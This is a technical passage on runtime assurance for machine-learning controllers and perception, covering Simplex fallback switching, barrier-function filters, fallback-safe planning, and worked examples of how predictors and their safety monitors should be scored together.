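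The advanced controller can be a neural network. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrain the network during operation after it proposes an unsafe command, and later return control to it. ASTM International's aviation standard F3269 describes a similar arrangement, in which a safety monitor disengages a complex function and starts a recovery function.

### The safety argument

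Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, state the argument for a system that moves in discrete steps. They call a set of states $R$ recoverable if

- $R$ contains no unsafe state, and
- from every state in $R$, one step under the fallback controller leads to a state in $R$.

At each step, the decision logic lets the advanced controller act only if the resulting state lies in $R$. Otherwise the fallback acts.

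If the system starts in $R$, it stays there and so never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction. The switching rule ensures that the next state is in $R$ when the advanced controller acts, and the second condition ensures this when the fallback acts. The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller, so that controller can be a network, a buggy upgrade or a human.

It assumes that the decision logic has the correct current state and can compute the next one. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller must always run on time. In the 1995 design, the safety software can have a higher priority on the processor, so that a runaway program cannot take up its computing time.

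Checking only that the next state is safe doesn't guarantee that the system stays safe. Miller and colleagues show this with a system of three states. From the first, the advanced controller leads to a second state that is still safe, but from there both controllers lead to the third, which is unsafe. Checking several steps ahead doesn't solve the problem, because one can always make the inescapable path to the unsafe state longer than the number of steps checked.

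### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ with speed $v$. The fallback controller applies the brakes, which slow the car by $b$. Since the stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)$, the recoverable set consists of all states with

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The monitor checks every $\tau$ seconds, and between checks the advanced controller may accelerate by up to $a$. In the worst case the car covers $v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2$ before the next check and reaches a speed of $v + a\tau$. The advanced controller may therefore continue only if

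$$d \ge v\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

At 10 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s², $a = 2$ m/s² and $\tau = 0.1$ s, the car may cover 1.01 metres before the next check and then needs 10.40 metres to stop from 10.2 m/s, so the switch must come at about 11.4 metres.

A rule that only looked for a collision within the next 0.1 seconds would not brake the car until the obstacle was about a metre away, and the car would hit it at 9.5 m/s. Looking 1.1 seconds ahead happens to be enough at 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s the car covers about 23 metres in that time and needs almost 43 metres to stop.

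If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the monitor must switch to the fallback controller about 14.0 metres from the obstacle. A car whose monitor is still set for 5 m/s² may start braking 10.4 metres from the obstacle at 10.2 m/s and then hit it at 4.6 m/s. The monitor and the fallback software both worked as designed and the induction is still valid, but the physical model was wrong. Engineers could assume 4 m/s² from the start, but then the monitor would interrupt the advanced controller 2.6 metres earlier on dry roads too.

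The measured distance to the obstacle must also be accurate. If the measurement can be off by half a metre, the threshold has to rise by half a metre. If the error margin comes from conformal calibration and covers 95 per cent of cases, the guarantee is no longer absolute. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes this problem in a laboratory where an overhead vision system located small cars, which sometimes collided. In Crenshaw's Simplex design, the vision system outputs a confidence with each position, and a car stops if its position is too uncertain.

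Control can return to the advanced controller as soon as the check passes again, because the induction holds however often the system switches between controllers. But the proof doesn't limit how often the fallback acts, so a monitor that always triggers braking also counts as safe.

The rule can also be stricter than necessary. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the advanced controller alternates forever between two safe states, but the fallback would fail from one of them. The recoverable set contains only the other state, so the monitor never lets the advanced controller act. The same happens if a car could steer around the obstacle but its fallback can only brake. A fallback that could also swerve would have a larger recoverable set, so the monitor would allow the advanced controller more actions.

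### Finding the recoverable set

For the braking car, the recoverable set follows from the formula for stopping distance. Foo describes Sha's method for systems with more variables. The limits on the state, such as a maximum engine speed, form a many-sided shape in the state space. Switching to the fallback at the boundary of this shape is too late, just as braking right in front of a wall is too late to prevent a collision. Engineers therefore look for a region inside the shape that the state never leaves while the fallback is in control.

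Suppose the system under the fallback follows $\dot x = Ax$, where $x$ is the deviation from the desired state. The engineers look for a positive definite matrix $P$ such that $A^\top P + PA$ is negative definite. Then $V(x) = x^\top P x$, known as a Lyapunov function, decreases along every path, since

$$\dot V = x^\top (A^\top P + PA)\,x < 0 \quad \text{for } x \neq 0.$$

A path that starts inside the ellipsoid $V(x) \le 1$ therefore stays inside and approaches the desired state. Standard optimisation software can find the largest such ellipsoid that fits within the limits.

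Real systems are only approximately linear, and some switch between modes with different equations. For those, *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses barrier certificates to find the recoverable region. If engineers have to determine the region by experiment, as Foo notes they may for some chemical processes that have no precise model, the induction depends on measurements.

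Black-box Simplex, one of the designs that Miller and colleagues compare, avoids computing the whole set. It stores a sequence of safe commands for the fallback, which for the car would be a braking sequence that ends at a standstill. The decision logic accepts a new command only if such a sequence will still be available afterwards.

### Filters that change the command

A switch replaces the advanced controller's command entirely. A filter changes it only as much as safety requires. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe a filter for an aircraft that a neural network flies in formation. It solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

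$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command that the network outputs, and $h$ is a control barrier function, which is zero or positive exactly on the set of states that the system must stay in. The first two terms add up to the rate of change of $h$, where $L_f h$ is the part independent of the command and $L_g h\,u$ is the part due to it. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing with $\alpha(0) = 0$, so $h$ can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at the boundary.

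If $\alpha(h) = kh$ for some constant $k > 0$, the constraint is $\dot h \ge -kh$. Then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-kt}$, so $h$ stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. This argument treats time as continuous. If a computer holds each command for 0.1 seconds, the proof must also cover the time between updates.

For the braking car, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$ works. The constraint becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{kh}{v} - 1\right),$$

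where $u$ is the acceleration. The table gives the resulting limits at 10 m/s with $b = 5$ m/s² and $k = 1$ per second, next to the switching rule from above.

| Distance to the obstacle | Filter: highest permitted acceleration | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 2.0 m/s² | No intervention |
| 20 m | 0 | No intervention |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² | No intervention |
| 10 m | −5.0 m/s² | Full braking |

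The filter starts to limit the car at 24 metres and then slows it gradually, while the switch does nothing until 11.4 metres and then brakes as hard as it can. With $k = 5$ the filter would start at 12.8 metres and behave more like the switch. A smoother ride therefore requires earlier intervention. Both methods use the same $b$, and neither proof holds if the brakes are weaker than $b$ assumes.

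The choice of $h$ matters more than the optimisation. The distance $d$ alone is unsuitable because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the command, so the constraint would give the filter no way to influence the car. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that meets the distance requirement because it is at the minimum permitted separation, but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. So $h$ has to take speed into account.

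Hobbs and colleagues would not rely on the filter alone. In the flight test they analyse, if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of conditions, a separate switch returns it to its normal flight controls, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

### Fallback plans that do not need the camera

The braking check requires the distance to the obstacle, which many vehicles estimate with a camera and a neural network. In the dark, the monitor could therefore fail along with the controller. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) use a fallback that relies only on measurements that stay reliable when the network fails. For an aircraft taxiing on a runway, a network estimates the position and heading from camera images, while encoders measure the speed. If the network fails, the aircraft can still use the measured speed to brake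 to a standstill.

Sinha and colleagues build on model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. At each step, their controller computes two plans. The normal plan uses the camera-based estimates to perform the task. The fallback plan uses only the reliable measurements and must end in a recovery set, a set of safe states that the system can stay in without the camera. The fallback plan must succeed for every disturbance within known limits and every camera error up to a chosen bound.

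Both plans must begin with the same command. After that command, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid, even if the camera fails at that moment. If the camera keeps working, the rest of the fallback plan shows that the next planning problem also has a solution, so a valid fallback always exists until an alarm. This argument is the same induction as for Simplex, with a plan in place of a precomputed set.

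The fallback plan also changes how the system behaves before anything goes wrong. In one simulation, a drone must cross a road without landing on it. It slows down and stays able to land on the near side until it has found a plan that reaches the far side. A drone that looks for a fallback only after its vision has failed comes down on the road.

The proof requires an alarm no later than the first moment at which the camera error exceeds its bound. The monitor uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and Sinha and colleagues calibrate its threshold on runs that contain such a fault. From each of these runs they take a single score, the one at the first fault. If $N$ calibration runs contain a fault, then

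$$P(\text{no alarm by the first fault} \mid \text{a fault occurs}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \mathrm{TV}.$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the distributions of situations at the first fault in calibration and in use. If it is zero, a total of 5 per cent requires at least 20 runs with a fault. The limit applies to runs with a fault, so a large number of uneventful runs cannot make a poor detection rate look better.

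Adding a monitor normally changes the system's behaviour, so the runs on which engineers calibrated the monitor no longer represent the system in use. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by collecting the calibration runs with the same planner and a supervisor that has access to the true camera error and triggers the fallback at the first fault. Up to the first fault, a run in use unfolds as it would have during calibration, unless the real monitor raises an alarm earlier, in which case the fallback plan is still valid. The mix of weather must also stay the same, because otherwise nobody can tightly bound the last term without further assumptions.

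The method was tested in a flight simulator on 900 runs, after calibration on 100. The network had been trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the test conditions included rain, snow and darkness. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for tolerances as low as 5 per cent. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80 per cent of the stopped aircraft would have left the runway without the fallback, and the other stops were unnecessary.

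The guarantee covers only the first fault. The method also does not allow a return to normal control, so an aircraft that stops during a shower must remain stopped after the shower ends.

### Learned filters

The proofs so far need equations for how the system moves. Nobody has such equations for hazards that show up only in camera images, so researchers have begun to learn the filter itself. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for a robot arm that must not spill the contents of a bag.

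They first train a world model $F$, a network that compresses images into a short description $z$ and predicts how $z$ changes after a command $u$. A classifier gives each description a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for failures. The filter then requires a function $V$ that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_u V\big(F(z,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V(z)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the robot acts as safely as it can. The descriptions $z$ with $V(z) \ge 0$ form a recoverable set, from which the robot can still avoid failure. The filter lets a command pass if $V$ remains high enough after it, and otherwise replaces it with the command that gives the highest $V$.

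The Simplex induction would apply if $F$, $\ell$ and $V$ were exact, but in practice all three are approximations. Reinforcement learning yields only an approximate $V$, and a single state where $V$ has the wrong sign is enough to break the induction. At ten checks per second, a filter that wrongly accepted one command in 10,000 would do so about every 17 minutes. Even an exact $V$ would prove safety only inside the world model, which may predict badly for situations missing from its training data. The description $z$ may also omit something important, such as a weak battery, so that a recoverable state and an unrecoverable one have the same description.

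A monitor can treat uncertain states as unrecoverable, as the humanoid robot's monitor does. This reduces the risk from unfamiliar situations, but only where the uncertainty estimate is high. Conformal calibration of the filter can restore a guarantee that holds on average, with the same limits as any other average guarantee.

Miller and colleagues offer a theorem for a learned switching rule. They reward the rule for each step on which the advanced controller acts and penalise it for reaching an unsafe state. If the largest reward per step is $r_{\max}$, future rewards count less by a factor $\gamma$ per step and the system has $n$ states, a penalty of

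$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

is large enough that an optimal rule with a non-negative total reward must be safe. But the theorem concerns the optimal rule, and training a network gives no assurance of finding it. For their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states with the maximum length of a run. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and 400 steps, the penalty is then about 1,500 times the reward for a step. They evaluated the network after each round of training and chose the best performer among the versions that had been safe. The safety of that version is a test result.

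*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping large general-purpose models out of direct control. The models would instead help to build an explicit description of the scene, with objects and distances that other software can check, and a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller would supervise the system in operation. This makes proofs about the system possible again, but they take the description as given. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, the verified controller can fail to brake for that person even though its proof is correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the interface to report "unknown" when the evidence is poor, and they list the accuracy of such descriptions among the open problems.

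### When the predictor and the monitor fail together

Suppose the predictor errs in 1 per cent of cases and the monitor misses 5 per cent of errors. Multiplying these rates gives the correct rate of undetected errors, 0.05 per cent of cases, only if the failures are independent. Foo notes that nobody has a method to assure independence even between programs written by separate teams. A predictor and a monitor often share a camera and training data, so they are likely to fail on the same images.

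Now let 10 per cent of cases be hard, for instance because of glare. In hard cases the predictor errs 9.1 per cent of the time and the monitor misses 41 per cent of errors. In the others the figures are 0.1 and 1 per cent. For a million cases this gives:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Predictor errors | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
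| Monitor's miss rate, averaged over cases | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Undetected errors | 9 | 3,731 | 3,740 |

The averages are still 1 and 5 per cent, but about 0.37 per cent of cases now end in an undetected error, more than seven times as many as independence would give. In general, let $e(x)$ be the probability that the predictor errs in case $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the monitor would miss an error there. If nothing links the two failures apart from the difficulty of the case, the share of undetected errors is

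$$E[e(x)\,m(x)] = E[e(x)]\,E[m(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}(e, m).$$

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both the predictor and the monitor. If nothing is known about the covariance, the only safe assumption is that the monitor misses every error, which gives 1 per cent.

Engineers who test the monitor separately can easily overlook this. If they corrupt the predictor's output in randomly chosen cases and count the alarms, they measure a miss rate of 5 per cent. The miss rate for the predictor's own errors is 37 per cent, because most of them occur in hard cases. Engineers therefore need to run both components on the same cases and count the predictor's errors that the monitor misses. In this example, 10,000 representative cases would contain about 100 errors, of which about 37 would go undetected, instead of the five expected from the separate test. But 10,000 easy cases would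 contain only about ten errors, and probably none would go undetected. Engineers should also break the results down by condition, since the number of undetected errors would double if hard cases made up 20 per cent of actual use.

The covariance can also be negative. If the monitor used radar and missed 0.5 per cent of errors in glare but 5.5 per cent otherwise, its average miss rate would still be 5 per cent, and undetected errors would fall to about 0.01 per cent. A monitor that works well where the predictor is weak can therefore leave fewer errors undetected than one with a lower average miss rate.

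Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, identify a case in which multiplication is justified. One channel, A, is complex and fails on a random demand with probability $p_A$. The other, B, is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in service. Let $p_B$ be the probability that it is not perfect. The system fails only if A fails and B fails too, which requires B to be imperfect, so

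$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

Differences in difficulty between demands cannot make A's failure depend on B's imperfection, because B is either perfect or imperfect on every demand. If A fails on 1 per cent of demands and the probability that B is imperfect is also 1 per cent, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 0.01 per cent. The engineers' estimates of $p_A$ and $p_B$ can still be dependent, for example if both rest on the same misunderstanding of what the system has to do.

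A short, verified braking check could plausibly be perfect, provided that the braking performance it assumes is correct. A learned monitor known to miss 5 per cent of errors is certainly imperfect, so $p_B = 1$ and the bound is no better than the failure rate of the predictor alone.

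## How predictor and mechanism are scored together

Proofs do not establish how often a learned predictor and a learned monitor fail on the same case, so engineers have to measure it. But they often score the predictor, its uncertainty estimate and the monitor separately, and each can score well even when the combination performs poorly.

### The predictor's own errors

For a predictor that forecasts the small car's distance $d$ from the track line, the simplest score is the mean absolute error at each horizon $k$,

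$$E_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \hat d_{i,k} - d_{i,k} \rvert,$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts. Averaging over horizons discards useful information. If the error is 2 centimetres at 10 frames, 6 at 30 and 22 at 60, the average of 10 describes none of them. A fallback controller that needs three seconds of warning, or 30 frames, depends on the second figure.

When a predictor labels each frame safe or unsafe, its accuracy is the share of labels that are right. If the car is safe in 95 per cent of frames, a predictor that always outputs "safe" is 95 per cent accurate but never gives a warning. The F1 score, $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, can reveal this failure. $TP$ counts the cases correctly assigned to the class of interest, $FP$ those wrongly assigned to it and $FN$ those wrongly left out. The constant predictor scores 0 if the class of interest is "unsafe" and about 0.97 if it is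 "safe", so an F1 score means little unless the researchers state which class they used.

A forecast of a distance or a steering angle is never exactly right. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that someone must therefore choose a threshold above which a deviation counts as a failure. The threshold affects every later score, because a monitor that catches most errors above 10 centimetres may miss many between 5 and 10.

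### Calibration and the base rate

Let $p_i$ be the stated probability that the car will be safe, and let $s_i$ be 1 if it was safe and 0 if it was not. To check calibration, engineers sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability. In each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ forecasts, they compare the average stated probability $\bar p_b$ with the share $\bar s_b$ of cases that turned out safe. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps:

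$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar s_b \rvert.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - s_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both.

Suppose the car is safe in 900 of 1,000 frames. Predictor A assigns every frame a 90 per cent chance of safety, so it is useless for telling a clean turn from a coming crash. Predictor B assigns 99 per cent to 800 frames, of which 792 are safe, and 54 per cent to the other 200, of which 108 are safe. Those 200 frames contain 92 of the 100 unsafe ones. Both predictors have zero calibration error, but B has the better Brier score, 0.058 against 0.090 for A.

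When all forecasts in a bin are equal, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar p_b - \bar s_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar s_b - \bar s)^2 \;+\; \bar s(1-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the base rate, the overall share of safe cases. The first part is miscalibration and the last is the same for every predictor on the same data. The middle part rewards a predictor for finding groups of cases that differ from the base rate. It is zero for A and 0.032 for B.

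*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), an earlier study of image-controlled cars, found in its experiments that well-calibrated chances of safety were easier to predict over long horizons than safe or unsafe labels. This may be partly because a predictor can stay calibrated by moving its forecasts towards the base rate as the future becomes harder to foresee. However, Mao and colleagues note that compounding forecast errors can also distort the predicted chances, so calibration at long horizons is not guaranteed.

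The calibration error also depends on the bins. Suppose one bin covers forecasts from 80 to 100 per cent. Half of its forecasts are 85 per cent and come true 95 per cent of the time, and the other half are 95 per cent and come true 85 per cent of the time. The average forecast and the average success rate are both 90 per cent, so the calibration error is zero even though the predictor ranks the two groups the wrong way round.

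A monitor that only compares a score with a threshold needs correctly ranked scores, but they don't have to be calibrated. Squaring every probability would ruin the calibration, but if the threshold were squared too, the monitor would raise the same alarms. Calibration matters when a planner uses the probability itself, for example to weigh a 2 per cent chance of a collision against a delay.

### Coverage together with width

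For regions, coverage likewise means little without the width. Suppose the car may stray up to 30 centimetres from the line and the forecast is 15. A margin of 6 centimetres shows that the car will stay on the track. With a margin of 20, the car might leave the track and a cautious monitor would raise an alarm, so regions that are wider than necessary cause false alarms.

The interval score combines coverage and width. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with failure probability $\delta$ and an actual outcome $d$, it is

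$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\delta}\max(l-d,\; d-u,\; 0).$$

The first term is the width, and the second charges for the distance by which the outcome lies outside. With $\delta = 0.05$, each centimetre outside costs as much as 40 centimetres of width. Three invented predictors show the effect:

| Margin on each side | Coverage | Average distance outside, when missed | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
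| 6 cm | 95% | 2 cm | 16 |
| 20 cm | 95% | 2 cm | 44 |
| 4 cm | 85% | 3 cm | 26 |

The third predictor has the narrowest intervals but misses too often to win.

### The monitor as a detector

Take 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong. A monitor flags 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the correct ones.

| | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
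| Accepted | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The monitor misses 10 of 50 failures (20 per cent) and raises false alarms in 95 of the 950 cases without a failure (10 per cent). Of its 135 alarms, 40 are real, which gives a precision of about 30 per cent.

These figures are for one threshold. Lowering it catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of errors caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all correct predictions.

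Some researchers instead fix the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of correct predictions. Ferreira and colleagues then report the share of errors that the monitor catches. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the share it misses, called FPR95 (FPR stands for "false positive rate"), so the two figures add up to one. A missed error is a false positive in that paper because "positive" means a prediction that the monitor accepts as correct. Ferreira and colleagues use "positive" for a prediction that the monitor rejects.

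The share of alarms that are real depends on how common errors are, although the AUROC and the false-alarm rate do not. Suppose the predictor improves to 5 errors per 1,000 frames and the monitor still catches 80 per cent of them, with the same 10 per cent false-alarm rate. It raises 4 real alarms and about 99.5 false ones, so fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms are real. At ten frames per second, that is roughly one false alarm a second. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4 per cent.

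### Alarms that come in time

A count of flagged frames does not show when the alarm came. Suppose the car leaves the track and the predictor is wrong for 20 frames in a row. A monitor that flags the last 16 of them catches 80 per cent of the errors, but it cannot prevent the departure if all 16 frames come after it.

Engineers therefore also record the lead time and compare it with the time the fallback controller needs. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs two seconds to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose the monitor detects 40 of 50 failures, or 80 per cent, but only 30 of them with at least two seconds of warning. The useful detection rate is then 60 per cent.

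Average lead time can mislead because it excludes missed failures. A monitor that misses every sudden failure and catches only slow ones will seem to give early warnings, and one that raises an alarm at the start of every run will have the longest lead time. A maximum lead time is even less informative. Khan and colleagues surveyed a study of a drone monitor, developed with more than 5,000 simulated flights, that predicts unsafe states up to 50 seconds ahead. Readers cannot tell from that maximum how much warning an operator would usually get.

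### Risk against the share accepted

Research on selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer, plots the remaining risk against the share of predictions accepted. That literature calls this share "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of an interval. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish two kinds of risk:

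$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{errors accepted}}{\text{predictions accepted}}, \qquad \text{generalised risk} = \frac{\text{errors accepted}}{\text{all predictions}}.$$

For the monitor in the table, the selective risk is 10/865, or 1.16 per cent, and the generalised risk is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. Selective risk is the chance that a prediction is wrong given that the monitor has accepted it, whereas generalised risk is the chance, before the monitor runs, that a prediction will be both wrong and accepted.

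The difference grows when researchers average over all thresholds. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended measuring the area under the selective risk curve. They compared methods from four research fields, and plain softmax confidence performed best overall. (It did little better than chance on the small car, but the task there was to recognise unusual conditions rather than wrong answers.) Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, argued that the area under this curve gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

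If exactly one of 1,000 predictions is wrong, it adds about eleven times as much to the area when it ranks first by confidence as when it ranks 500th. At rank 1, the error is the only accepted prediction at the strictest threshold, one of two at the next, and so on. With generalised risk, the ratio is only about two, because an error at rank 1 is accepted at about twice as many thresholds. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and switching to generalised risk substantially altered the rankings on five of them.

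### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

All of these scores treat an error as an error, whatever the car does next. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three scores that can take the consequences into account. The evaluator first chooses two return functions. The safety return $R^S(x)$ adds up how safe the system will be after the prediction for input $x$, and the mission return $R^M(x)$ adds up how much of its task it will accomplish. Let $f$ be the predictor, $m$ its monitor and $f^*$ a perfect predictor. With averages over the conditions of use, the scores are

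$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= E\big[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big],\\
\text{residual hazard} &= E\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big],\\
\text{availability cost} &= E\big[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big].
\end{aligned}$$

In practice, the evaluator averages over a labelled test set, which has to represent those conditions.

The simplest choice sets $R^S$ to 0 when the prediction is wrong and no alarm follows, and to 1 otherwise. It sets $R^M$ to 0 when the monitor flags a correct prediction, and to 1 otherwise. For the 1,000 predictions in the table, the average safety return is 0.950 without the monitor, 0.990 with it and 1 for a perfect predictor. The safety gain is therefore 0.040 and the residual hazard 0.010, which equals the generalised risk. The monitor lowers the average mission return from 1 to 0.905, an availability cost of 0.095. Under this choice, justified alarms do not reduce the mission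 return, although a car that stops at every alarm stops for those too, which brings its stops to 13.5 per cent of cases.

The simple returns also give every error the same weight, however dangerous it is. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking one speed limit for a slightly lower one is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit. Suppose 5 of the 50 errors are dangerous and the other 45 count a tenth as much. The predictor's hazard is then 0.0095. The monitor catches 80 per cent of the errors, but if its ten misses include all five dangerous ones, its gain is 0.004, so it removes only 42 per cent of the hazard.

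The choice of returns mattered a great deal when Guerin and colleagues tested an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A network looked for pedestrians, and a monitor stopped the car if image contrast was low or if detections were inconsistent from frame to frame. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, glare and missing pixels, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
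|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard and loses few frames when it is scored on detector errors (first row). When it is scored on accidents (second row), it prevents half of them but takes away 80 per cent of the driving time. The second loss is larger because the car never restarts after a stop, so a false alarm loses all the remaining frames rather than one.

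A false alarm can also make the system less safe. Guerin and colleagues scored a monitor for a drone that has to choose an emergency landing zone. If the monitor rejects a good zone and no other remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so the safety gain can be negative. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), a companion study, also found that some monitors with good individual scores added little to the safety of the whole drone.

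#### Two checks on published scores

Rejecting cases at random gives a baseline for the simple returns. If a predictor's hazard is $h$ and a monitor rejects a random share $q$ of cases, its expected gain is $qh$ and its expected cost is $q(1-h)$. Rejecting 135 of the 1,000 predictions at random would gain about 0.007, so the monitor's gain of 0.040 from rejecting the same number is well above this baseline.

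Other monitors do less well by this standard. Guerin and colleagues compared two on a network that classifies small photographs, some with altered brightness. The first monitor used features from an autoencoder and had a gain of 0.184 and a cost of 0.304. The second used the classifier's own features and had a gain of 0.074 and a cost of 0.154. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have gained 0.158 for the first monitor and 0.074 for the second, so the second did no better than chance. The three runway monitors of Dario and colleagues had a combined gain of 0.097, compared with about 0.08 for random rejection.

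The second check adds the safety gain to the residual hazard. The term for the monitored system cancels, leaving the predictor's own hazard, so the sum must be the same for every monitor of one predictor on the same data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares five monitors for a network that detects objects in road images. The sums range from 0.396 to 0.475, so the monitors cannot all have been scored on the same errors on the same images.

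They also repeated the scoring, counting only misses that would matter for a collision with a stopped car ahead. Their own monitor, which uses readable rules about weather and image quality, then had a low residual hazard (0.005) and a low cost (0.032). But its gain was zero, so the low residual hazard was due entirely to the detector. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the test conditions, which they had already limited to those where the detector was reliable. That may be right, but then the test is not evidence that the monitor makes the car safer.

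### Why the pair needs one score

Suppose engineers can choose between two predictors, each with its own monitor. Both monitors have a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| Per 1,000 cases | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor errors | 50 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 40 (80%) | 15 (50%) |
| Safety gain | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Residual hazard | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| False alarms | 95 | 97 |
| All alarms | 135 | 112 |

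The predictor in pair B is more accurate, but pair A leaves a third fewer errors undetected. Pair A raises more alarms in total, but slightly fewer false ones. Safety gain alone would be a poor basis for choosing between the pairs, because a predictor with more errors to catch can score higher, while a perfect predictor scores zero.

The AUROC has a similar flaw. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method can improve the monitor's score by making the predictor worse, because the added errors may be easy to detect. Suppose a predictor makes 30 subtle errors per 1,000 cases, and its monitor has an AUROC of 0.70. A worse predictor makes the same 30 errors and 70 obvious ones, which the monitor ranks above correct predictions 99 per cent of the time. If the scores of correct predictions stay the same, the AUROC rises to 0.90, although the number of errors has more than tripled. This can happen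 whenever the uncertainty estimate requires a change to the predictor, such as adding dropout or training it with a different objective.

A monitor's score therefore does not carry over to another predictor. If engineers retrain the predictor from the first table and remove 30 of the 40 errors that the monitor caught, 20 errors remain, of which it catches 10. Its detection rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, although the monitor is unchanged and misses the same 10 errors as before. For this reason, Guerin and colleagues restrict their scores to one predictor in one operational design domain. Even there, the predictor and monitor have to be tested on the same cases, because separate tests do not reveal dependent failures.

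### What researchers do in practice

Ferreira and colleagues' survey, published in December 2024, covers monitors for perception, the part of a system that interprets sensor data. Most of the work it reviews concerns detecting unsafe predictions, and researchers usually score such detectors as binary classifiers. The survey lists only four studies that evaluate the whole system, besides the paper that defines safety gain. Two of the four concern simulated driving, one concerns an aircraft taxiing, and one concerns the drone's emergency landing.

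Four is a small number in a survey with 183 references, but it is not a measured share, because Ferreira and colleagues did not count the evaluations of each type or say that their list was complete. They organised their survey around safety engineering questions and describe no search procedure.

Khan and colleagues did count, in their November 2026 survey of uncertainty in cyber-physical systems. These are the most common ways of dealing with uncertainty in its 186 studies, some of which use several:

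| Approach | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and resource management | 72 | 38.7% |
| Simulation and digital twins (running models of the real system) | 58 | 31.2% |
| Security, privacy and resilience to attack | 43 | 23.1% |
| Probabilistic and Bayesian methods | 40 | 21.5% |
| Runtime monitoring | 37 | 19.9% |
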